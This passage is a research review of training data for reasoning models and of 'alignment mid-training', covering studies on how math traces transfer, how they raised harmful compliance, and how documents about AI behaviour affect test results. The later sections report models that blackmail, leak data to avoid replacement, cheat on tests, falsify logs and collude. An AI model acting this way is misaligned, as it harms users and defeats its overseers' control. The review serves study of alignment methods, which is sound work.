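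*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) shows how the second and third steps work. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments to build an open set of thinking traces, and at each stage kept the option with the best average on eight tests in mathematics, code and science. All 62 question sources they compared were in the same three subjects. Code questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3, compared with 36.4 from sixteen sources, so they used two.

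### The argument in print

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the whole argument in *Nemotron-CrossThink*. They describe mathematical problem-solving as symbolic and rule-based, and say that reasoning in law, history and social science "often relies on narrative structures, contextual knowledge, and heuristic strategies". They argue that a model should therefore practise several kinds of reasoning. They cite a book on number sense for the claim about mathematics but nothing for the claim about the other fields. They also group physics with law and history, so the division is rough.

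Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Reasoner* that mathematics and code dominate because their answers are easy to check and because competitions and exams supply plenty of problems. They also warn that training on these subjects alone can do harm, citing a set of traces that improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 4 to 6%. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists law, healthcare and business among the fields where rule-based checking is difficult.

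All three works concern reinforcement learning and mostly use questions with known answers. Applying their argument to ethical judgement, or to data from earlier training stages, is an extrapolation.

### Does mathematical reasoning carry over?

The main argument against needing other kinds of reasoning data is that good reasoning is general. A model that learns to check its work on equations may also check its work on a legal question. If so, developers can train on whatever is easiest to grade.

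Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that many that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than fine-tuned ones. To control for other differences, the researchers trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same mathematics problems. One imitated a larger model's traces, and the other received rewards for correct answers.

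| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
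| Spotting invented claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises well and that fine-tuning often makes models forget. To measure this, they use a transferability index:

index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

The model trained with reinforcement learning has an index of 79.6 for reasoning outside mathematics. Most of this comes from the planning test, where the base model scored so low that the relative gain is more than fivefold. Without that test, the index would be about 15. The published average of this model's scores on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests is 60.0, but the correct average is 51.0.

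The damage from fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%, and a score of 2.3 suggests the model rarely gave a usable answer. The medical result may be the most relevant to the argument, since reinforcement learning raised the mathematics average by 26 points but the medical score by only 2.6.

### Longer training changes the answer

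*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* challenges the claim that fine-tuning on mathematics does not transfer. The study fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long traces and measured its performance throughout training.

| Test | Base model | After one pass | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 42.2 | 55.1 |
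| GPQA Diamond | 41.8 | 44.6 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| Following instructions | 64.2 | 54.3 | 68.9 |

After one pass over the training data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, every score was above its starting point. Early in training, the model wrote extremely long answers and repeatedly followed unproductive paths, so researchers who stop training too soon may mistake a temporary decline for a permanent one.

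The type of data mattered too. Short human-written solutions to the same problems lowered the code score to 20.4 and the instruction-following score to 52.8. Traces from Countdown, which contain no scientific knowledge, raised GPQA Diamond to 53.0. This is good evidence that some reasoning habits carry over to other subjects. But the Countdown traces raised MMLU-Pro by only 3.6 points and slightly lowered instruction following.

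Transfer also depended on the model. With the same data, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got slightly worse at mathematics, falling from 58.9 to 56.2 on MATH500. Even among larger models, instruction following did not always recover. IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 fell from 55.2 to 42.3, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 fell from 51.1 to 46.9.

The study also compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same problems and for the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, scoring 63.3 on GPQA Diamond against 51.2 for the better of two reinforcement learning runs. The two methods used different amounts of compute, so this result doesn't reverse the earlier ranking in general, but it casts doubt on whether reinforcement learning always transfers better.

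### The cost to safety

Training on the same mathematics traces made the 14-billion-parameter model much more likely to help with harmful requests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* tested it on 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The base model complied fully with 20.0% of the requests. After training on the long traces, it complied fully with 53.7%, compared with 23.3% after training on the same problems and final solutions without the traces.

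After training on traces, the model often found reasons to comply, for example by deciding that a request was "for educational purposes". A program that searched for such phrases flagged 67.3% of its answers, compared with 31.0% after training without traces and 6.3% for the base model. The study suggests that long traces teach a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

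This is direct evidence that learning a style of reasoning on one subject can change a model's behavior on another. The traces were much longer than the solutions alone, though, so length may have contributed. The experiment also used base models without the safety training a finished assistant receives, so it doesn't show how much of the damage would remain after that training, or after later training on documents about how an AI should behave.

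The reply is partly right, because training on mathematics can greatly improve science, code and broad exam scores if the model is capable and the training long enough. But its effect on instruction following is inconsistent, and it made models worse at refusing harmful requests. Neither study tested whether a model could write a sound legal or ethical argument.

### Experiments with law, humanities and social science

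To test whether subjects other than mathematics help, Akter and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different mixtures of about 589,000 questions. A third of the questions were mathematical, and the rest covered science, economics, law, the humanities and social science. The general tests below are five collections of exam questions in many subjects, and the averages are unweighted means of the published scores.

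| Training questions | Five general tests | Two mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| Mathematics only | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
| General only | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Two parts general, one part mathematics | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.1 |

The mixture scored 1.61 points higher than mathematics alone on general tests but 3 points lower in mathematics, leaving an overall advantage of 0.3 points. Akter and colleagues describe the 1.61-point gain as an improvement in average reasoning accuracy, although it covers only the general tests. Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, showed the same trade-off, gaining 1.9 points on general tests and losing 3.9 in mathematics.

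The benefit was larger in the subjects furthest from mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on the mixture answered 20.6% more law questions and 13.3% more business questions correctly than the model trained on mathematics alone. On another set of exam questions, it answered 13.1% more law questions correctly. These gains are relative, so they can look large if the mathematics-only model answered few questions correctly, but they are the clearest evidence here for training on the subject one cares about.

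The model trained on mathematics alone beat the one trained on general questions alone, even on the general tests. This is weaker evidence that technical reasoning is the better foundation than it seems, because much of the gap came from how the program graded answers. It compared them word for word, and the multiple-choice answers included the full text of the chosen option. When Akter and colleagues asked for only the letter, the general-only score rose from 49.2 to 51.0, nearly equal to the 51.2 from mathematics. Some of the general questions also had unreliable answers. For one large synthetic set, the "correct" answer was whichever one DeepSeek-R1 gave most often.

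Training on several subjects also changed how the model reasoned. Its correct answers averaged 385 tokens on general questions and 622 on mathematics. Those of the model trained only on mathematics averaged 639 and 731, so its answers to general questions were nearly as long as its answers to mathematical ones.

Ma and colleagues collected about 230,000 questions from educational websites, covering physics, chemistry, finance, social science and the humanities as well as mathematics. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's scores from 51.6 to 62.8 on MMLU-Pro and from 26.3 to 42.9 on GPQA Diamond. These gains don't show how much the variety of subjects contributed, since training on mathematics alone can also raise these scores.

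Comparing results across papers is also risky. Ma and colleagues measured 59.4 on MMLU-Pro for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics. Akter and colleagues measured 48.9 for what appears to be the same model. This 10.5-point gap is far larger than most of the effects in dispute.

Some evidence suggests that skills also transfer from non-technical subjects to technical ones. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that was already very good at mathematics, code and science after fine-tuning, so NVIDIA concentrated its reinforcement learning on subjects such as the humanities and sociology. It reports significant improvements in all subjects. More technical training might also have helped, but the result counts against the assumption that non-technical training must reduce technical skill.

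All these experiments changed post-training data. The closest evidence for mid-training is the benefit of science data in *PRISM*. This makes it plausible that legal or historical reasoning data would also help at that stage, although science questions have much clearer answers than legal or historical ones. Liu, Neubig and Xiong's results are some evidence against the idea, since their small models gained almost nothing from mid-training on general knowledge.

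### Grading without a simple check

There are several ways to reward a model for good legal or ethical reasoning when a reference answer exists, despite the common objection that no program can recognise such reasoning. Ma and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. It accepted "4.9 N·m" for a reference answer of "4.9 J", which a rule-based checker had rejected. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* uses no checker and instead rewards the model for reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. It reports results at least as good as those from methods with a checker. *RLPR* (2025) also uses no checker and trains only on non-mathematical questions.

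Fine-tuning data may need less answer checking than reinforcement learning data. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of verifying and filtering the answers in their reasoning traces, and none improved results significantly. But the traces came from a model that was already good at the subjects they covered. If a model is weaker in ethics or law, its unchecked traces could repeat the same flaw thousands of times.

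For questions without a single reference answer, developers can use rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a model checks one by one. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used expert-written rubrics to train a 120-billion-parameter model on several kinds of professional work. For questions about documents, the reward was

reward = (*c* + 0.5*a*) ÷ 1.5

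where *c* is the share of requirements met, and *a* is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets eight out of ten requirements earns 0.53, and one that meets all ten earns 1.

The share of document questions for which the model met every requirement rose from 10.4% to 24.2%. The training also raised its success rate on office tasks by 8.0 points, although the model had never been trained with the software those tasks involve. But the share of tasks in which it broke the rules rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. A separate version, trained on office tasks with rubrics that penalised forbidden changes, broke rules less often (32.5%, down from 37.3%), so rubrics can apparently teach a model to follow such rules if they penalise violations.

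Surge AI, the company where Mehta and Chen work, built both the training data and the document test, so independent tests would be more convincing. The judge also received only the final answer or result, not the reasoning, so this kind of training can reward a good conclusion reached by poor reasoning, as a multiple-choice test can.

### Hedged answers and written-out reasoning

Current grading methods can discourage a model from admitting doubt. Akter and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "the sky is generally blue most times" when the reference answer is "Sky is blue". Their word-for-word comparison marks this wrong, although the hedged answer is arguably better. To avoid such problems, they kept only open-ended questions with answers of ten words or fewer, which excludes most questions that need a careful qualification. In another part of Mehta and Chen's training, the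 model read values from charts and scored zero for hedged answers, such as giving two alternative values. That rule is reasonable for reading charts but would be a bad one for training a model to forecast elections.

Another suggestion is to have experts write out their reasoning as training text. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* shows that human authorship isn't enough. The human-written mathematics solutions that lowered so many scores were short and often skipped steps. Training on model-written solutions to the same problems, also without long traces, gave scores 10 points higher on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Published court judgments similarly present a finished argument and leave out most of the lines of thought that the judge abandoned. Experts would have to record their abandoned lines of thought too, which would make each example expensive.

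### Scarce data and disagreement over good reasoning

Non-technical reasoning data is scarcer than technical data, and current methods of collecting it discard much of what exists. Ma and colleagues started from about 5 million web entries and kept fewer than 5%. They removed entries without a clear, short answer, and then any question that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong in all eight attempts, assuming it was ambiguous or faulty. This filtering makes the remaining questions more reliable but also removes the disputed questions on which a model might learn to weigh evidence.

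The tests have the same bias. Almost every gain reported for law or the humanities, including those in Olmo 3's mid-training experiments, is on multiple-choice questions, which don't score the argument behind an answer.

Better tests would require some agreement about what good reasoning is. Even though the documents in Mehta and Chen's test have definite answers, 49 of the experts' requirements were judged faulty in an audit. Removing these and clarifying 27 others increased the measured gain from 13.8 points to 18.6. In ethics, informed people disagree about the conclusions and how much weight each consideration deserves.

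People who disagree about a verdict may still agree about many faults in the reasoning. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case can both object to a brief that misquotes the statute or ignores the strongest argument against it, and a rubric can test for those faults without prescribing a verdict. Testing for them doesn't settle how much a promise should count against the harm of keeping it, so whoever writes the rubric has to decide that or leave it out. If the developer publishes the rubric with the data, outsiders can change that decision and train the model again.

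## Training documents meant to shape conduct

Several groups have added documents about AI behaviour to a model's training data and measured how the finished model behaves. This is the best-tested case of choosing data to shape a model's conduct rather than its skills. Most tests cover a few kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving developers, resisting shutdown and blackmailing people. Researchers call a model "aligned" if it behaves as its developers intend, and they use "alignment mid-training" to mean adding documents about AI behaviour after pretraining and before post-training.

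### Self-fulfilling misalignment

A base model learns from a great deal of text about AI, from novels in which a computer turns on its crew to research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. If the model is told that it is an AI assistant and that engineers plan to replace it, a likely continuation is that the assistant resists. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which Alex Turner set out in 2025, is that text about misbehaving AIs therefore makes models more likely to misbehave.

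Earlier work dealt with text that was itself objectionable. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model thus learned two distributions:

*p*(sentence | good) and *p*(sentence | bad)

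After training, the researchers had the model generate text only after the "good" label. The average toxicity of the output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels. Labelling from the start also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with labels. Korbak and colleagues concluded that undesirable text should stay in the data, so that the model learns from it without imitating it.

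### Pretraining on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text and mid-trained them on another 50 billion, varying only the material about AI. To measure the effect, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values.

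For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents, which include news reports, lectures and film plots, explain why the AI rejected the alternative. Each set was used to train a different model and made up about 1% of that model's training tokens. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents. For another model, Tice and colleagues removed the 8 to 9% of training documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds.

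The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Aligned documents have a large benefit, even on questions without matching documents. The evidence that misaligned documents do harm is weaker. The model trained on them scored 51%, where guessing would give 50%, so it may not have favoured either answer. The same documents did not change results on the textbook questions. The filtered model is better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because removing natural text alone improved its results. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI.

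Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, using the data Ai2 published for Olmo 3. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one. This was an early sign that the documents' topic might matter as much as the behaviour they describe.

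Adding the documents late worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Tice and colleagues took an ordinary model after mid-training and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from aligned documents. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on 11 times as much of this material throughout its training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applied a similar method to Llama 3.1 8B and also suggests that late placement may strengthen the effect, as it often does with other data.

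Training on the documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49 to between 45 and 47, a drop that Tice and colleagues call minimal. Some individual scores fell further. With documents throughout training, the score on the science test ARC Easy fell from 85 to 74, and the score on the common-sense test PIQA fell from 66 to 55. Adding the documents late in training lowered those two scores less, but it lowered MMLU from 53 to 47. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

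The biggest limitation is the test, in which a model picks one of two described actions. These models were too weak to carry out long tasks, and none went through reinforcement learning for reasoning.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) addresses both limitations, using a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI used the documents that Tice and colleagues had published. It trained one version on 230,000 aligned documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. A third version skipped this stage. All three then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents. The three versions did about equally well on graduate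 science questions and programming contests.

As expected, of the three versions, the one trained on aligned documents did best on the original two-option questions and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order mostly disappeared in seven chat-based tests. The two versions trained on documents scored about the same on five of them. The version trained on aligned documents behaved better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on hard trade-offs in fields such as health and law, where answers were graded on concern about long-term outcomes and respect for people's choices. Both did at least as well on all seven tests as the version trained on neither set.

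In the last group of tests, the model acted as an agent. Some tests gave it a chance to break rules secretly, and others set programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly. The version trained on aligned documents had the best results of the three on collusion between agents and on falsifying logs, and the worst on checking long documents.

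OpenAI has no firm explanation for why the misaligned documents helped. It suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the model, which could then learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning more efficiently. This is plausible, but the third version had no extra documents. A version trained on 340 million tokens about something else would show whether the topic mattered.

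OpenAI also says its result may not apply to alignment mid-training in general, because it tested only one kind of document, 340 million tokens may be too few, and documents might work better earlier in training. A model could also score higher because it has become better at recognising tests, without behaving better elsewhere.

A member of Tice's team replied that the differences on the original questions had persisted after heavy reinforcement learning, and that scores had also improved on some agentic tests resembling the documents. The team member accepted that most of the effect seems to come from making alignment concepts salient rather than from giving the model a good character to adopt. They added that the team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question.

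### Documents that explain values

The stories in those two studies describe what an AI did in a particular situation. Anthropic has tried training on documents that explain what a model should value and why.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about model specs, which describe how a developer wants its model to behave. For their first experiment, they wrote one spec that justified certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by affordability, and another that justified the same preferences by attachment to American culture. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.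 Because the fine-tuning data fitted both values, the earlier documents determined which one each model generalised.

In a more realistic test, the model acts as a company's email agent. It discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The table shows how often two 32-billion-parameter models took such harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
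|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good conduct with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents totaled only 41 million tokens. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. However, with up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen3 reached nearly zero without the documents, provided the examples included written reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may add little to large-scale reasoning training.

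The test was also closer to the documents than it seems. Although the models had never practised as email agents, Li and colleagues had written the spec to address self-preservation. They explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

Li and colleagues found that models trained on rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions, and that explaining the rules reduced this more than adding detailed rules did. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules of similar length to the reasons. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted the rules this way 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. Both additions also reduced harmful actions overall.

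Anthropic reports similar results for its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its model should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that act well. This reduced the blackmail rate in a test scenario to 19%, from 65% for a model that had only the later fine-tuning. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none targeted blackmail, so the gain can't come from copying the right answer. The gain also lasted through reinforcement learning, though that stage rewarded harmless behaviour.

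Kutasov and colleagues found more evidence that fine-tuning works better when the data includes reasons. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training conversations also reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked as well as 85 million tokens of conversations about resisting temptation. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. But they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

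### Constitutional documents at 120 billion parameters

Cho, Tice and colleagues tested constitutional documents on Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's open model with 120 billion parameters. They extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and had Claude write documents about them. Their reported corpus size of 394 million tokens counts the same material twice, once with blocks of explicit reasoning (258 million) and once without (137 million). They mixed the corpus evenly with ordinary high-quality text and compared the resulting model with one trained only on ordinary text.

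The models trained on the documents blackmailed 18.5 percentage points less often than the control after mid-training, 18.7 points less after supervised fine-tuning and 17.5 points less after further training on GSM8K. They also did better on unfamiliar safety questions at every stage. The documents did not lower scores on MMLU, GSM8K, ARC Easy or PIQA, a better result than Tice and colleagues got with their smaller models.

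Other gains disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, namely those on tests where a user pushes back, two values conflict, or the model believes nobody is monitoring it. The blocks of explicit reasoning and the order of the documents made little lasting difference. Cho and colleagues conclude that including constitutional content matters more than how it is structured. They did not try the same content as fine-tuning data, so they can't say whether mid-training was the best stage for it. They also used no reinforcement learning.

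### Google DeepMind's trait documents

Google DeepMind tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a short list of good traits. One dataset consisted of blog posts, emails, forum threads and research papers from a world in which Gemini has these traits. The other consisted of conversations in which the assistant shows them. The team compared the resulting models with one trained without either dataset, using four tests unlike the training data:

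- acting as a therapist for a client whose delusions escalate
- completing a task under pressure to break its constraints
- working as an email agent whose goals or autonomy are under threat
- holding a five-turn conversation with another model that tries to make it violate a trait

Training on conversations improved behaviour in all four tests. The documents helped in most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. Scores for chat quality and agentic coding stayed mostly flat in the final models.

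For weeks before the approach worked, the documents brought no benefit and often severely damaged the model's skills. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one already trained to chat, and to plan which trait each document would show, and how and why.

A dataset can also teach a habit that no single example would reveal. Google DeepMind wrote many conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification of an unclear request, to encourage the model to do the same. Each conversation looked reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Before training on a dataset, the team now searches it for patterns that occur too often.

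### Fine-tuning that conflicts with the documents

In most of the successful experiments, the fine-tuning that followed the documents either agreed with them or was neutral. Real post-training data is less consistent. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a small amount of it contradicts the documents.

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes AIs that follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another describes AIs that choose the cheapest crew. They mid-trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then trained it on 8,192 example decisions for which both approaches gave the same answer. On test decisions where the two approaches differ, the model mid-trained on the charter documents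 followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model mid-trained on the other set chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite approach. After this change, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The second still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, which is closer to indifference than to the reversal that Baines and colleagues describe. When asked about the charter in conversation, the first model gave answers that were about as accurate and supportive as before.

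This sensitivity is understandable, because choosing the cheapest crew fit every altered example, while the charter fit only 98%. To keep following the charter, the model would have had to treat the other 2% as mistakes. But a developer can't be sure that millions of post-training examples contain no similar hints of a competing rule, so the result is a serious problem for anyone relying on the documents alone.

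Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the next step was supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

The documents only partly taught the models rules that the fine-tuning examples never used. With the documents, GLM-4.5-Air complied with two such rules 53% of the time, up from 19%, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules instead of giving worked examples of them. The charter is a hard test because it consists of procedures, such as settling ties by registry rank, that no model could work out from a general commitment to fairness. The experiment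 therefore doesn't refute the claim that explained values carry over to new cases.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to prepare a model for bad post-training data. The documents describe a research setting, marked by an invented word, where AIs misbehave, though they behave well elsewhere. They mid-trained Nemotron 3 Super on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on conversations full of dangerous advice, with the invented word in the prompt. When tested without the word, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. In other tests, average misalignment was 17% for the model trained on the documents and 41% for the other.

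The idea resembles the labels that Korbak and colleagues used. The result did not hold reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the training prompts brought the bad behaviour back. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it deliberately gives harmful advice was simpler, reduced dangerous advice further, and needed no mid-training.

### Removing and rewriting harmful text

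Another approach removes harmful text from the corpus. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions a classifier then checked them. The stricter filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents. The researchers replaced the removed text with other text and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the result.

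The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics but did as well as before on general tests. They resisted relearning those topics through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas other researchers had undone most earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, such as web search results.

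In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that removal alone made behaviour worse. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, gave them safety training, and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, because harmless fine-tuning often weakens safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
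| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues reduced the rate further, to 8.4%, by marking unsafe passages during pretraining and steering the model away from text likely to need the mark.

The moral education data consists of articles that explain why certain requests are harmful. Of these datasets, it is the closest to training text for ethical reasoning, although the test measured refusals, not the quality of arguments. Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the rewritten text (10.2) or the refusals (8.5). It was added last, when there was less left to improve, so this comparison may understate its value.

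O'Brien and colleagues suggest why removal worked for them but not for Maini and colleagues. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model can't learn it without them. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't require such knowledge, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. The filtering result from Tice and colleagues doesn't fully fit this explanation, because removing text about AI reduced a tendency to choose badly, though aligned documents reduced it much more.

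### Why the results differ

The table compares the main studies that added documents about how an AI should behave.

| Study | Documents | Tokens | Later training | Distance of tests from documents | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Stories of AIs' choices | 0.5 to 5.5 billion | Supervised and preference training | Close | Large |
| OpenAI | The same stories | 340 million | Reasoning training without safety data | Close to distant | Small when close, none on average in agentic tests |
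| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a spec | 41 million | Fine-tuning on matching conduct | Same theme, new format | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution and stories | Varied | Fine-tuning, then rewards for harmlessness | New scenarios | Large |
| Cho and colleagues | Constitutional values | 137 or 258 million | Supervised fine-tuning | Close and distant | Lasting for blackmail, brief under pressure |
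| Google DeepMind | Gemini's traits | Not stated | Supervised fine-tuning | New formats | Gains on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | Rules and examples of their use | 190 million in the main test | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Same task | Large but fragile |

The tests' distance from the training text is the best-supported explanation. OpenAI varied that distance while keeping the model and documents the same, and the effect shrank as the tests moved away from two-option questions. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, since the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* reduced blackmail without mentioning blackmail.

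The effect of these documents probably also depends on later training. OpenAI rewarded only correct technical answers, which did not reinforce the behaviour its model had learned from stories. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned on conduct that agreed with the spec. Baines and colleagues found that the same documents had different effects depending on whether later training used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Their result also suggests that reinforcement learning can weaken the influence of a model's intended values on its behaviour while leaving its knowledge of them intact.

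The amount of text and the size of the model explain less of the difference in results. Li and colleagues found a large effect with about an eighth as many tokens as OpenAI used, and Cho and colleagues found a lasting effect in a 120-billion-parameter model.

The remaining possible explanation is the content of the documents. Explanations of a model's values may carry over to new situations better than stories about particular choices, and the comparison of specs with and without reasons supports this. But Anthropic's fictional stories worked as well, perhaps because they narrate the character's reasoning, and adding blocks of reasoning made little difference in Cho and colleagues' study. No study has compared models trained on each kind of document using the same reasoning training and agentic tests. OpenAI's pipeline would be suitable for this comparison, with Anthropic's constitutional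 documents replacing the stories and an equal amount of unrelated text as a control.
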